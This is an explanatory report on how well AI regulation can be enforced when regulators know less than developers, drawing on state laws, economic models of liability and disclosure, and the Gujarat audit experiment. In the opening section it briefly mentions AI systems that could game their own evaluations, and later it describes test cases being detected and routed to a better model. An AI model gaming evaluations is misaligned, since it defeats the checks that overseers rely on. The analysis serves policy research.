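# Which AI rules stay enforceable when regulators know far less than developers

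## The knowledge gap and the five kinds of rule

AI regulation is the law and official practice that govern how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Its newest branch covers frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Each statute identifies them by thresholds such as computing power or revenue. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that the European Union's AI Act covers more models and a wider set of harms than any of the state laws.

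These laws face an old problem that economists call information asymmetry. A firm knows its own product and conduct, while the official judging them knows mainly what the firm hands over. In AI, the knowledge gap is the difference between what a developer knows about its system and conduct and what the regulator can find out. Law can still work despite such a gap, as tax offices know less than taxpayers and still collect taxes, but the gap weakens some rules more than others. A rule is enforceable if the authority can detect a breach, prove it, and punish it heavily enough that the firm is better off obeying. A firm can also game a rule without breaking it, by meeting the written or measured requirement while defeating the rule's purpose.

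### Capability, conduct and knowledge

An invented company, Larkfield, illustrates the parts of the knowledge gap. It has finished training a model and wants to release it in three weeks. A serious test of whether the model can carry out a cyberattack without human help would take two months and cost $5 million, so Larkfield skips it. Some weeks earlier, one of its engineers warned in a memo that the previous model had come close to carrying out such an attack. An outside regulator does not know what the model can do, that Larkfield skipped the test, or that the memo exists.

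The system's capability differs from the other items because Larkfield doesn't know it either. In *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, Howell (2024) points out that even insiders are still learning what their technology can do. Howell borrows Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which people can measure, and uncertainty, which they cannot, and objects that European and American rules both assume developers have a clear notion of the risks. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotope ratios, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds no counterpart for cognitive abilities. Disclosure can remove a trade secret, but it does little for an overseer who lacks the capacity to judge the system, and even less once a system can game its own evaluations. So some of what a regulator does not know about capability lies outside the knowledge gap, because the developer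 does not know it either. Larkfield's case is more ordinary, because a test exists and the company chose not to learn the answer.

Conduct leaves records, so Larkfield's staff are not the only people who could know that nobody ran the test. Anyone who could read the company's computing logs would know too. The regulator's problem here is access, and it is worst when a developer uses a model only inside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) observes that regulators have no independent way to determine which internal systems exist, what those systems can do or how staff use them.

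The memo concerns what the firm knew, which in law often separates fault from bad luck. Companies can keep such knowledge to themselves for a long time, as other industries show. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, recounts that tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm of smoking while the companies paid for public statements that stressed doubt. Strong evidence of the link to lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, but the companies did not settle with the states until 1998, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. ExxonMobil's researchers likewise projected global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company called such projections uncertain in public. In both cases, though, independent scientists could study the harm from outside, which they cannot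 do with an unreleased model.

### Low capacity, in rich countries and poor ones

A low-capacity regulator is one with too few experts, too little access or too little money to judge the regulated product itself. A ministry in a poor country may lack all three. Rich countries also have low-capacity regulators, such as New York City's consumer agency, which has to police hiring software, or a national evaluation unit that has good scientists but only a few.

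Expertise is scarce because regulators, including the European Union's AI Office, compete with developers for the same people. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023) reported that fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs chose government work. Regulators who have expertise can still lack access. CSIS reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates models before release under agreements with five large companies, and that the federal framework of June 2026 for such access is voluntary. Access also includes computing power. At a panel covered in *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026), Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law warned that only people who can afford the chips and the model usage will be able to do the research that holds laboratories to account.

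A shortage of money is the easiest kind to fix through legislation. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed version (the text before final passage), charges each large developer a share of the cost of administering the law. But a fee does not produce experts, and an agency without them relies on the industry for information. Von Knebel, in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, calls this information capture and considers it especially insidious in technical fields.

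### Five steps of enforcement

To enforce any rule, an authority has to do five things:

1. identify which firms the rule covers;
2. observe what they do;
3. prove a breach;
4. impose a penalty;
5. make the penalty exceed what the firm gained by the breach.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, illustrates all of them. The law (archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and it puts the heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Officials can check revenue fairly easily, but training compute is harder to check because training happens in private data centers. New York makes large developers file a statement identifying themselves, whereas California assumes that officials will find them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*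 points out that officials need facts such as training compute to show that the law applies to a company, but they cannot compel those facts until they have shown that it applies. A developer could also avoid the compute threshold by training several models below it and combining their outputs, as Guha and colleagues note. Incidents can fall outside the law too, as an OpenAI hacking incident did under SB 53, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

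To observe developers, California relies on reports from the developers themselves, their employees and members of the public. The act itself gives officials no power to inspect a developer or test its models. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify. The act protects employees who report dangers only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents, so Larkfield's engineer might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

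Proving a violation is harder than it looks, because a false statement about risk does not violate SB 53 if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. The memo would be important evidence here. Even with proof, only the Attorney General can sue, so whether a breach is penalized depends on that office's priorities.

SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of the revenue at which the heavier duties begin. Larkfield saved $5 million, so even certain punishment for one violation would leave it $4 million ahead. If it thinks it has a three in four chance of escaping punishment, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million for obeying to be the cheaper choice. These figures leave out damage to reputation and the possibility that the Attorney General charges several violations at once. Illinois allows penalties of up to $3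 million for repeat violations, according to Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

### Five kinds of rule

A process mandate, which scholars also call management-based regulation, requires a firm to plan, test, document or manage risk in a set way. Under SB 53 a large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains, among other things, how it looks for dangerous capabilities and responds to them. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain that under this approach companies design the safeguards and government verifies their claims, because companies hold much of the expertise. The regulator must therefore know what an adequate process looks like and whether the firm follows the one it wrote down. Otherwise the result may be what *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in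 Industry* (2026) calls symbolic compliance, in which a firm adopts the documents and review procedures but carries on as before. Skipping a cyberattack test is a breach if Larkfield's framework promises one before every release, but probably not if the framework promises testing "where appropriate".

Outcome liability is a duty to pay for harm after it happens. A firm pays under negligence only if it failed to take care, but under strict liability it pays whatever process it followed. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive imposes liability for defective products regardless of fault and extends to AI, according to Inside Privacy. Its recitals treat AI developers as manufacturers (DataGuidance, 2024). The directive applies to products that companies place on the market after December 8, 2026, the corrected date given in Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*.

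An injured person and a court enforce this kind of rule. They must know that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but under strict liability they need not know how the developer ran its tests. Because defect and cause are hard to show from outside, the directive gives claimants access to evidence and allows rebuttable presumptions on both points, according to HLC's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* (2026). Larkfield would face no liability when it skipped the test, but it would face a claim if the model later injured someone. If the harm exceeded Larkfield's assets, the company would be judgment-proof, meaning that it could not pay all the damages, so the full amount could not deter it.

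In a third-party audit, someone other than the firm or the regulator checks the firm. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois is the first state to require such audits of frontier developers. Lawmakers in California and New York included outside review in their bills but later removed it. The Illinois requirement takes effect in January 2028. Under the engrossed bill, the developer chooses and pays the auditor each year, may not tie the fee to the result, and must give the auditor access to its unredacted documents. The state receives a redacted report. The regulator therefore needs to know less about the model but more about the auditor's competence and honesty. Guha and colleagues fear that auditors who serve whoever hires them, under standards that are easy to bend, will approve firms without real scrutiny. One way to detect this is a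 backcheck, which independently re-measures a random sample of what the auditor reported. If Larkfield's framework had promised the test, the auditor would ask for the results and find none.

A disclosure rule obliges a firm to publish information or report it to an authority. SB 53 makes large developers publish, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. The EU's AI Act has a comparable duty to report serious incidents, which LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes as partly a means of combating information asymmetry. Such rules take few resources to run, but to enforce them the regulator must know whether a statement is true and what the firm left out. A lack of incident reports may mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody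 reported it. Larkfield would have to publish a summary with the cyberattack test missing, or write something false and risk a penalty.

A borrowed default is a standard, approval or decision that one authority adopts from another authority or a standards body. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that declares its intent to follow the designated text, and meets it, then also complies with the state's reporting duties. The Illinois bill applies the same approach to the whole act, provided the federal text also requires comparable audits. The borrowing authority can leave the technical judgment to someone else, but it must still know whether the standard suits its own purpose, whether the firm meets it, and whether the body that issued it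 has since weakened it. Sometimes there is no published standard to borrow. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that when this happens with a requirement of the EU's AI Act, the provider's own documentation tends to determine what the requirement means in practice. Larkfield would breach a borrowed rule only if the borrowed text required the test.

### Evidence from older fields

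Drug companies and banks knew more than their regulators long before AI developers did, so officials in both fields have had decades to learn which rules firms can get around. A drug company runs trials on its own product and brings the results to an agency, much as a developer evaluates its own model. Banks' products, like those of AI developers, change faster than the rules about them can. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites financial services as an area where American law regulates the company itself for that reason, and proposes the same for frontier AI.

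Neither comparison is exact. Medicine has an agreed test, the randomized controlled trial, while AI still lacks a rigorous science of evaluation, according to Bommasani and colleagues. A bank's bad loans eventually appear in its accounts as measurable losses, which a supervisor can compare with the risk the bank estimated. But if an AI developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a thousand, there may never be an event to check that estimate against.

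The evidence on enforceability starts with economic models of what a less-informed regulator can achieve under stated assumptions, and with Cary Coglianese and David Lazer's conditions for leaving the planning to firms. Field experiments on auditors, inspectors and reporting come next, followed by the long records of drug regulation, of measured standards that banks, rating agencies and a carmaker gamed, and of rules that authorities borrowed from one another. The evidence about AI itself is the most recent and comes last. It consists of compliance counts under New York City's hiring-audit law, the first enforcement of frontier AI laws, lawsuits and consumer-protection cases, and accounts by outside reviewers who tried to verify what developers had told them.

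## Economic models of enforcement by a regulator who knows less

Economists usually model enforcement as a calculation by the firm. The firm compares what it gains by breaking a rule with the penalty it expects, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. With g for the gain, d for the probability of detection and F for the penalty, the firm obeys when

d × F ≥ g

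The economist Gary Becker introduced this way of thinking about crime in 1968. The probability d covers every step from noticing the breach to seeking the penalty, so it can be small. If officials notice one breach in four, can prove half of those, and seek a penalty in a fifth of the cases they can prove, d is only 2.5 percent. The condition assumes that a firm calculates and cares only about money, so it leaves out managers who would obey anyway.

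Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer from the previous section, can spend $30 million on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. This reduces expected harm by $50 million, so society is $20 million better off in expectation if Larkfield buys the precaution, but whether Larkfield is better off depends on the rule.

A fine of $1 million per violation will not persuade Larkfield to take the precaution. Even if it were certain to be caught, it would save $30 million by paying a $1 million fine, so officials would have to charge at least 30 separate violations. A fine of 3 percent of turnover is a much stronger deterrent. If Larkfield's turnover is $50 billion, the fine is $1.5 billion, and obeying pays once the probability of detection reaches 2 percent. The 2.5 percent calculated above would be enough, but if officials sought a penalty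 in only a tenth of the provable cases, d would fall to 1.25 percent and Larkfield would skip the precaution. A fine tied to turnover is also weak against small developers. A developer with a turnover of $500 million would owe $15 million, half the cost of the precaution, even if officials caught it every time. AI statutes contain both kinds of fine.

### Liability or regulation

Under regulation, Larkfield is fined for skipping the precaution whether or not anyone gets hurt. Under liability, nobody checks the precaution beforehand, but Larkfield pays if the accident happens. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four factors that decide which approach works better: whether the firm or the authority knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. If the firm knows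 more, that favors liability, which leaves the choice of precautions to the firm. If the firm couldn't pay or might escape a lawsuit, that favors regulation.

The mathematics is in Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. A firm that spends x on care has an accident with probability p(x), and the accident does harm h. Society wants the lowest possible total of care and expected harm, x + p(x)h. The firm has assets y and faces a lawsuit with probability q, so it minimizes

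x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets. The firm takes the right amount of care only if a lawsuit is certain and its assets cover the harm.

If Larkfield has $4 billion in assets, it can lose at most $4 billion in the accident, so the precaution saves it 0.5 percent of that, or $20 million, in expected liability. That is less than the $30 million cost, so Larkfield skips the precaution. If Larkfield could instead pay in full, but had only a 50 percent chance of being held liable by a court, the expected saving would be $25 million, and it would still skip the precaution. For the precaution to be worth its cost, Larkfield would need at least $6 billion in assets if liability were certain, or at least a 60 percent chance of liability if it could pay in full.

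Courts can raise damages to make up for the defendants who escape liability. Shavell's encyclopedia article *Liability for Accidents* (2008) gives the rule, which is to divide the harm by the probability of liability. Larkfield would then owe $20 billion instead of $10 billion. But higher damages deter only a firm that can pay them. If Larkfield had exactly $10 billion in assets, the precaution would still save it only $25 million in expected liability, and it would need $12 billion in assets for the precaution to pay for itself. A developer that is both hard to sue and short of assets is therefore harder to deter than either problem alone suggests.

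Shavell lists several responses to judgment-proof firms, including minimum asset requirements, criminal liability, and liability for a party that has some control over the firm. Insurance can also help victims, but insurers can face the same knowledge gap as regulators. An insurer who can see how careful developers are can charge careless ones more, which gives developers the incentive to take care that damages would otherwise provide. An insurer who cannot see this will usually sell only partial cover, because a fully insured firm has little reason to be careful. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) reports that major insurers have tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies.

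Regulation can work even when developers couldn't pay for the harm they cause, but the regulator's ignorance limits it. In Shavell's model, the regulator knows how harm varies across the industry but not how much harm a particular firm could do, so it has to set one standard for all. Suppose half of all developers could cause $2 billion of harm and the other half $14 billion, and each can buy the same $30 million precaution. It prevents $10 million of expected harm at a low-risk developer and $70 million at a high-risk one. Because the average benefit is $40 million, the regulator requires the precaution from everyone, which wastes $20 million at each low-risk developer. If developers were instead certain to be held liable and each had $14 billion in assets, only the high-risk ones would buy the precaution. If each had only $4 billion, none would buy it, and the uniform standard would be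 better despite the waste.

In general, regulation does better than liability when firms have few assets, are rarely sued or closely resemble one another. Otherwise, liability does better. Often the best policy uses both, with a lower standard than regulation alone would need, because liability pushes the more dangerous firms to exceed it. But if firms' assets or the chance of being sued are low enough, liability adds nothing beyond what the standard achieves.

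Shavell's model assumes that the regulator lacks information about harm but can enforce its standard perfectly, so that no firm operates until it meets the standard. A low-capacity agency may be unable to tell whether an AI developer has met it. The basic model also assumes that every firm knows how much harm it could do, which is doubtful for AI. In an extension, Shavell lets the regulator know something about the risk that firms do not, and a standard can then correct firms that underestimate the danger. An AI agency could do this only if it had good evaluators of its own.

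Administrative costs favor liability over regulation when accidents are rare. In *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, Shavell (2012) notes that authorities ordinarily check compliance with regulation whether or not harm occurs. If each of a hundred developers has a 1 percent chance of an accident, an agency must review all hundred, while a court, which acts only after an accident, would expect to review one. But court reviews are expensive. Shavell's 2008 article cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for each dollar that victims receive. Under negligence, though not under strict liability, the court must also determine how much care was reasonable and how much the firm took, so a lack of expertise is a problem for judges as well as regulators.

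An agency can copy part of this saving. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Regulating Algorithms*, distinguish the stage a rule governs from the time when officials check compliance. Officials can wait until something goes wrong to check whether a trained model met the rule, but they then lose the chance to prevent the harm. They would ask whether the model was reasonable when the firm released it, so they would be less likely to punish a firm for bad luck. In the paper's economic model, however, the regulator learns what was in the training data. A real agency would need a legal right to see that data and staff who could interpret it.

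### When process mandates make sense

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, argue that a process mandate is most justified when officials cannot tell which precaution is right and cannot measure whether a product is safe. They distinguish rules by the stage of a firm's work they govern. A technology standard specifies the equipment or methods firms must use, which works if firms are similar and their technology is stable. A performance standard specifies the result firms must achieve, which works if government can measure that result cheaply. If firms vary and results are hard to measure, government can instead use a process mandate, which requires firms to study their own risks and plan for them. Frontier AI fits this description fairly well, since the technology changes quickly and there is no settled way to measure a model's safety.

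One of their main examples is food safety. American rules require meat and poultry processors to identify the hazards at each stage of production, choose the points where they can control them, set a limit at each point, and keep records. The firm picks the limits and the methods. The law also requires inspections of carcasses by sight and smell, but microbes are hard to detect that way, so these rules supplement the inspections.

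Coglianese and Lazer also model the firm's decision. The firm must pay for planning before it learns whether carrying out the plan would be profitable. In one of their examples, planning has a 10 percent chance of revealing a way to save $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so the firm plans if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10 percent chance that planning reveals a measure that helps only the public, and the regulator will force the firm to adopt it at a cost of $2 million, the expected value of planning falls to minus $100,000 and the firm doesn't plan. An AI developer that expects officials to act on a bad test result has the same reason not to run the test, so a rule that requires developers to fix known dangers also needs to require them to look for dangers.

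A duty to plan can be enough when the firm's interests and the public's overlap. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but does not require them to follow the plan. In one survey, about 80 percent of facilities nevertheless reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. But Larkfield, with $4 billion in assets, would spend $30 million on its precaution to save $20 million in expected liability. Because it would lose $10 million, Larkfield will not carry out a plan that recommends the precaution unless officials can make it do so.

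To enforce a process mandate, officials need access to the data behind the firm's plan, enough technical skill to judge whether the plan fits the data, and a way to check that the firm carried it out. If officials lack the skill, firms are likely to submit plans that minimize their own costs. Coglianese and Lazer admit that nobody has a clear definition of good management. If a rule asks for "appropriate" procedures, inspectors may be unable to enforce it consistently, and some may read it in the firm's favor. A more detailed rule is easier to enforce but removes the flexibility that justified the mandate. Access alone is not enough. The US Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat and poultry plant, yet the General Accounting Office reported in 2002 that they typically lacked the expertise to evaluate the plans.

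A firm will likely do what the regulator can see and little else. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) model an AI vendor that chooses how easy its system is to audit and how much to spend on reducing harm. Customers buy only if auditability reaches a set minimum. The vendor meets that minimum exactly and reduces harm only as far as the expected penalties make worthwhile. In their worked example, the chance of harm is 60 percent if the vendor does nothing, and eliminating it is best for society. When customers find it costly to switch and there are no independent audits, the vendor leaves a 37 percent chance of harm. Making it easier to switch lowers this to 27 percent, because customers then have more reason to monitor the vendor. Adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero. However, Burnat and Davidson choose the strength of the audits themselves,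 and a low-capacity regulator would have to find the auditors and get them access.

### Menus that make firms reveal their costs

A regulator who cannot observe a firm's costs can sometimes learn them by offering the firm a choice, a method economists call screening. In *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (1982), David Baron and Roger Myerson studied a monopolist that knows its own costs and a regulator who knows only how likely each cost level is. The regulator offers several combinations of price, output and subsidy, designed so that firms with different costs prefer different combinations.

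Suppose two developers can each run a full safety program, one for $10 million and the other for $30 million, but the regulator can't tell which is which. If the regulator offers each of them $30 million to run the program, both accept, and the low-cost developer keeps $20 million as profit. Economists call this profit an information rent because the developer earns it only by knowing something the regulator doesn't.

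Suppose the regulator instead offers a choice between the full program for $20 million and half a program for $15 million, where half a program costs each developer half as much. The high-cost developer would lose $10 million on the full program and break even on the half, so it takes the half. The low-cost developer makes $10 million either way, so a slightly higher payment for the full program is enough to make it choose that option. Their choices reveal their costs, and the rent falls from $20 million to about $10 million, but the public gets only half a program from the high-cost developer. The regulator can reduce the rent further by asking even less of that developer, but it cannot get the full program from both without paying rent.

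Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole (1986) added effort to the problem. Their regulator can see what a project cost, but not whether a low cost came from hard work or favorable circumstances. The solution is again a menu of contracts. A firm that expects low costs picks a contract close to a fixed price and keeps most of what it saves. A firm that expects high costs picks one that reimburses more of its spending but leaves it less profit.

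AI regulators rarely pay developers for safety, but they could offer lower fees, faster approval or fewer inspections. They would still have to know roughly what costs are possible and how likely each one is. They would also have to keep their promises. If a low-cost developer expected regulators to use its choice to cut its payment to $10 million next year, it would pretend to have high costs from the start. Most of all, regulators would have to check that a developer that was paid for the full program ran it. A menu reduces what the regulator must know before the firm chooses, but it doesn't make the checking afterward any easier. A low-capacity regulator that offered lighter inspection in return for a promise of thorough testing might end up with less inspection and no more testing.

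### Silence and the burden of proof

In theory, disclosure requires less of the regulator, because safer firms have a reason to publish their results, which exposes the rest. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made this argument in separate papers in 1981, and economists call the process unravelling. Suppose five developers have models with yearly accident probabilities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in a thousand. If nobody discloses, buyers assume the average, 3, so the two safest developers gain by publishing their results. Buyers then know that the silent ones average 4, so the developer at 3 publishes too. The average among the silent rises to 4.5, and the developer at 4 publishes. The most dangerous developer gains nothing by publishing, but buyers can infer its risk because it is the only one still silent.

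The argument holds only if developers cannot lie, publishing costs them little, buyers draw the right conclusion from silence, and everyone knows that the developer has the information. These conditions are all harder to meet in AI, especially the last, because a developer can choose not to test. Suppose each of the five developers has only a 50 percent chance of having run the test, and buyers cannot tell which ones have. A silent developer may now be an average one that never tested. If developers with results of 4 or 5 stay silent, the average risk among the silent is about 3.4 in a thousand. A developer with a result of 4 therefore looks safer by hiding it, so unravelling stops with the worst results still secret. A duty to test would remove the excuse of not having tested, provided that officials could tell whether a test took place.

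Buyers also have little reason to punish a developer for staying silent about harm to other people. In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, customers pay less for a system that may harm them, but the risk to everyone else doesn't affect the price. A developer whose system could help strangers carry out cyberattacks might lose no sales by failing to disclose that risk.

Even when buyers aren't suspicious of missing evidence, the law can make it count against a developer by requiring the developer to show that its model is safe. The developer, which is the better-informed party, then has a reason to produce information. If regulators instead have to show that the model is dangerous before they can stop its release, the developer benefits when they know little. Drug approval puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, and the presumptions in the EU's product liability rules apply some of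 the same logic in court.

Shifting the burden of proof to the developer still requires someone with the expertise to judge the proof. It also lets the developer choose which evidence to submit. If an unsafe model has a 5 percent chance of passing a test by luck, a developer that runs 20 independent tests has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one pass to show the regulator. Officials therefore need to know how many tests the developer ran as well as the results it submitted. And if there is no convincing way to prove that a model is safe, officials must either block every model or accept weak proof, and an agency under pressure from industry will probably accept weak proof.

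### Requirements that firms can beat by mixing models

A regulator can make developers bet on their own compliance instead of judging their arguments. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies a regulator who sees only how a system behaves on a limited set of test cases. A developer pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a license that ties what the developer may charge to the test results. Suppose the fee is $10 million and a developer can earn $30 million if its system passes but nothing if it fails. A developer whose compliant system passes 90 percent of the time can expect to earn $27 million, so it enters. One whose non-compliant system passes 20 percent of the time can expect $6 million, less than the fee, so it stays out. The regulator doesn't need to see inside either system, and the scheme allows for tests that sometimes give the wrong result.

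Singh and colleagues then ask which requirements a regulator can enforce this way, keeping out every non-compliant developer while admitting every compliant one. They prove that this is possible only if the non-compliant distributions of test results form a credal set, which is a closed and convex set of probability distributions. Convexity means that a random mixture of two non-compliant systems must also be non-compliant.

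Many reasonable requirements do not meet this condition. Suppose a rule requires a hiring model to make errors for fewer than 10 percent of men and fewer than 10 percent of women. Model A has error rates of 4 percent for men and 14 percent for women, and model B has the reverse. Both fail. A company that sends each applicant to A or B at random has a 9 percent error rate for both groups, so it passes without improving either model. If the regulator treated this result as a failure, it would also reject an honest company whose single model has a 9 percent error rate for each group, because the test results look identical. A limit on the overall error rate does not have this weakness, since any mixture of two models with overall error rates above 10 percent also has one above 10 percent.

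This result means that regulators who use checklists may be able to enforce each item alone but not the whole list, because a company can mix systems that fail on different items. Whether this is gaming depends on the purpose of the rule. The mixture achieves equal average treatment, but it defeats a rule meant to keep models that treat one group badly off the market.

The proof also assumes that the developer knows how its system will perform and enters only if it expects a profit. The regulator must be able to collect the fee, control what the developer may charge, and test the same service that customers get. A low-capacity regulator may be unable to do any of these. If a company could recognize the regulator's test cases and send them to a better model, the regulator would learn nothing from the results about the service customers get.

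### Limited release when the developer disagrees about the risk

A developer may hide nothing and still underestimate the danger. Suppose the precaution would reduce the chance of an accident from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, but Larkfield believes the reduction would be from 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent. Larkfield then expects to save only $10 million, so it will not spend $30 million on the precaution, even if it has unlimited assets and is certain to be held liable for an accident.

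In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, the developer and the regulator disagree about how much harm to expect. Charging damages after harm occurs fails because an optimistic developer does not expect to pay them. A tax on expected harm, charged before release, avoids that problem, but it does not produce the right amount of testing unless the regulator adjusts it for the developer's beliefs. A developer that had to report those beliefs would exaggerate its worry to lower the tax.

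Their solution is to control how many people may use the system, in two stages. First the regulator decides whether to allow a full release. This is right when

u − i ≥ (N + χ)e

Here u is the benefit to one user, i is the expected harm to that user, and e is the expected harm that each additional user causes to every household. N is the number of households, and χ measures how much of the harm the developer bears. Suppose a user gains $90, net of expected harm to that user, and each additional user costs each of a million households a fiftieth of a cent. Each user then causes $200 of total harm, which exceeds the $90 gain, so a full release would make society worse off. The developer bears at most one household's share of that harm, a fiftieth of a cent per user, so it releases the system to everyone.

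If the condition fails, the regulator allows only a beta test, a trial release to a limited number of users. It then uses the results to decide whether to permit a wider release or order the developer to withdraw the system. The regulator sets the limit from its own estimates, so it does not have to know what the developer believes. An optimistic developer will sell as many licenses as the limit allows. The mechanism also works in a version of the model where developers cannot pay for all the harm they cause.

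Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example of such a test. Anthropic chose that restriction itself, so the example shows that limited release is practical, but not that a government could impose it on an unwilling company.

The model's assumptions favor the regulator. It measures social welfare by the regulator's own beliefs, so the regulator can be mistaken about the risk only through lack of data. In practice, a low-capacity regulator could easily set the limit too high or too low. The model also makes the trial's results public, whereas a real agency might depend on the developer to report them. A trial can also miss rare disasters. If the chance of Larkfield's accident is proportional to the number of users, a trial with 1 percent of them has one chance in 10,000 of revealing it. Withdrawal must also be possible.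 If a company publishes an AI model's weights for anyone to download, the release cannot be undone, so the regulator must make a single decision with the information it has at the start. Guerreiro and colleagues themselves expect liability to work well when developers know much more than regulators, disagreement is small, and courts can make developers pay.

### Weak rules that reduce safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find that a weak safety standard can leave an AI product less safe than no standard at all if it applies only to the company that adapts the system for a particular use, such as medicine. In their model, a general-purpose developer builds the system and this specialist adapts it. Each can invest in safety and in performance, and they bargain in advance over how to share the revenue.

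An invented example shows one way this could happen. Without regulation, the developer contributes three units of safety and the specialist adds two, for a total of five. The government then requires the specialist to bring the total to at least four. The developer knows that the specialist must now make up any shortfall, so it contributes only one. The specialist adds just the three needed to meet the legal minimum, which leaves the product with four units instead of five.

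Laufer and colleagues find the opposite when the standard is stronger and applies to both companies. Each can then rely on the other to invest, and both can end up better off than without the rule. This matters for governments that prefer to regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying models.

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, "weak" means a low standard, not poor enforcement. The model includes strict penalties for non-compliance, which a low-capacity regulator may be unable to impose. If companies expect to get away with missing a high standard, they may treat it as a low one, and the same harm could follow. This extension is plausible, but Laufer and colleagues don't prove it.

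### Combining imperfect rules

Most of these models are built to find the best rule, but a low-capacity regulator may only need a combination of rules that is good enough. If Larkfield has $4 billion in assets and officials detect only 1 percent of breaches, the fine of 3 percent of turnover has an expected cost of $15 million, and certain liability adds $20 million. Neither alone would make Larkfield spend $30 million on the precaution, but together they would, because they total $35 million.

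The margin is thin. If a court would hold Larkfield liable only half the time, liability contributes $10 million and the total falls to $25 million. If Larkfield holds the optimistic view of the risk described above, liability contributes only $4 million even when it is certain, and the total is $19 million. The fine contributes $15 million either way, because it depends on Larkfield's beliefs about the regulator, not about the accident. Better detection is therefore more useful than higher damages when a developer dismisses the danger. At a detection rate of 2 percent, the fine would be enough by itself.

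Shifting the burden of proof is one cheap way to improve detection. If Larkfield must file evidence of the precaution before release, an official with no technical training can tell whether the evidence was filed, but not whether Larkfield took the precaution. Checking that requires an inspector or auditor, who may be careless or depend on Larkfield for the next contract.

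## Field experiments on auditors, inspectors and reporting

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, much as bond issuers do with credit rating agencies. The state's environmental regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, was responsible for about 20,000 plants. The Gujarat High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because the board's own inspections seemed to be failing.

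### The Gujarat audit experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an audit scheme whose written rules looked strict. Auditors visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the board. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for filing inaccurate reports. If a plant submitted no audit, the board could close it and cut off its water and electricity.

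Prices suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300. Board officials thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and hardly reviewed them.

The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers placed 233 plants under new rules, chosen at random, and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

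1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within two weeks and always unannounced. These were the backchecks.
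4. In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

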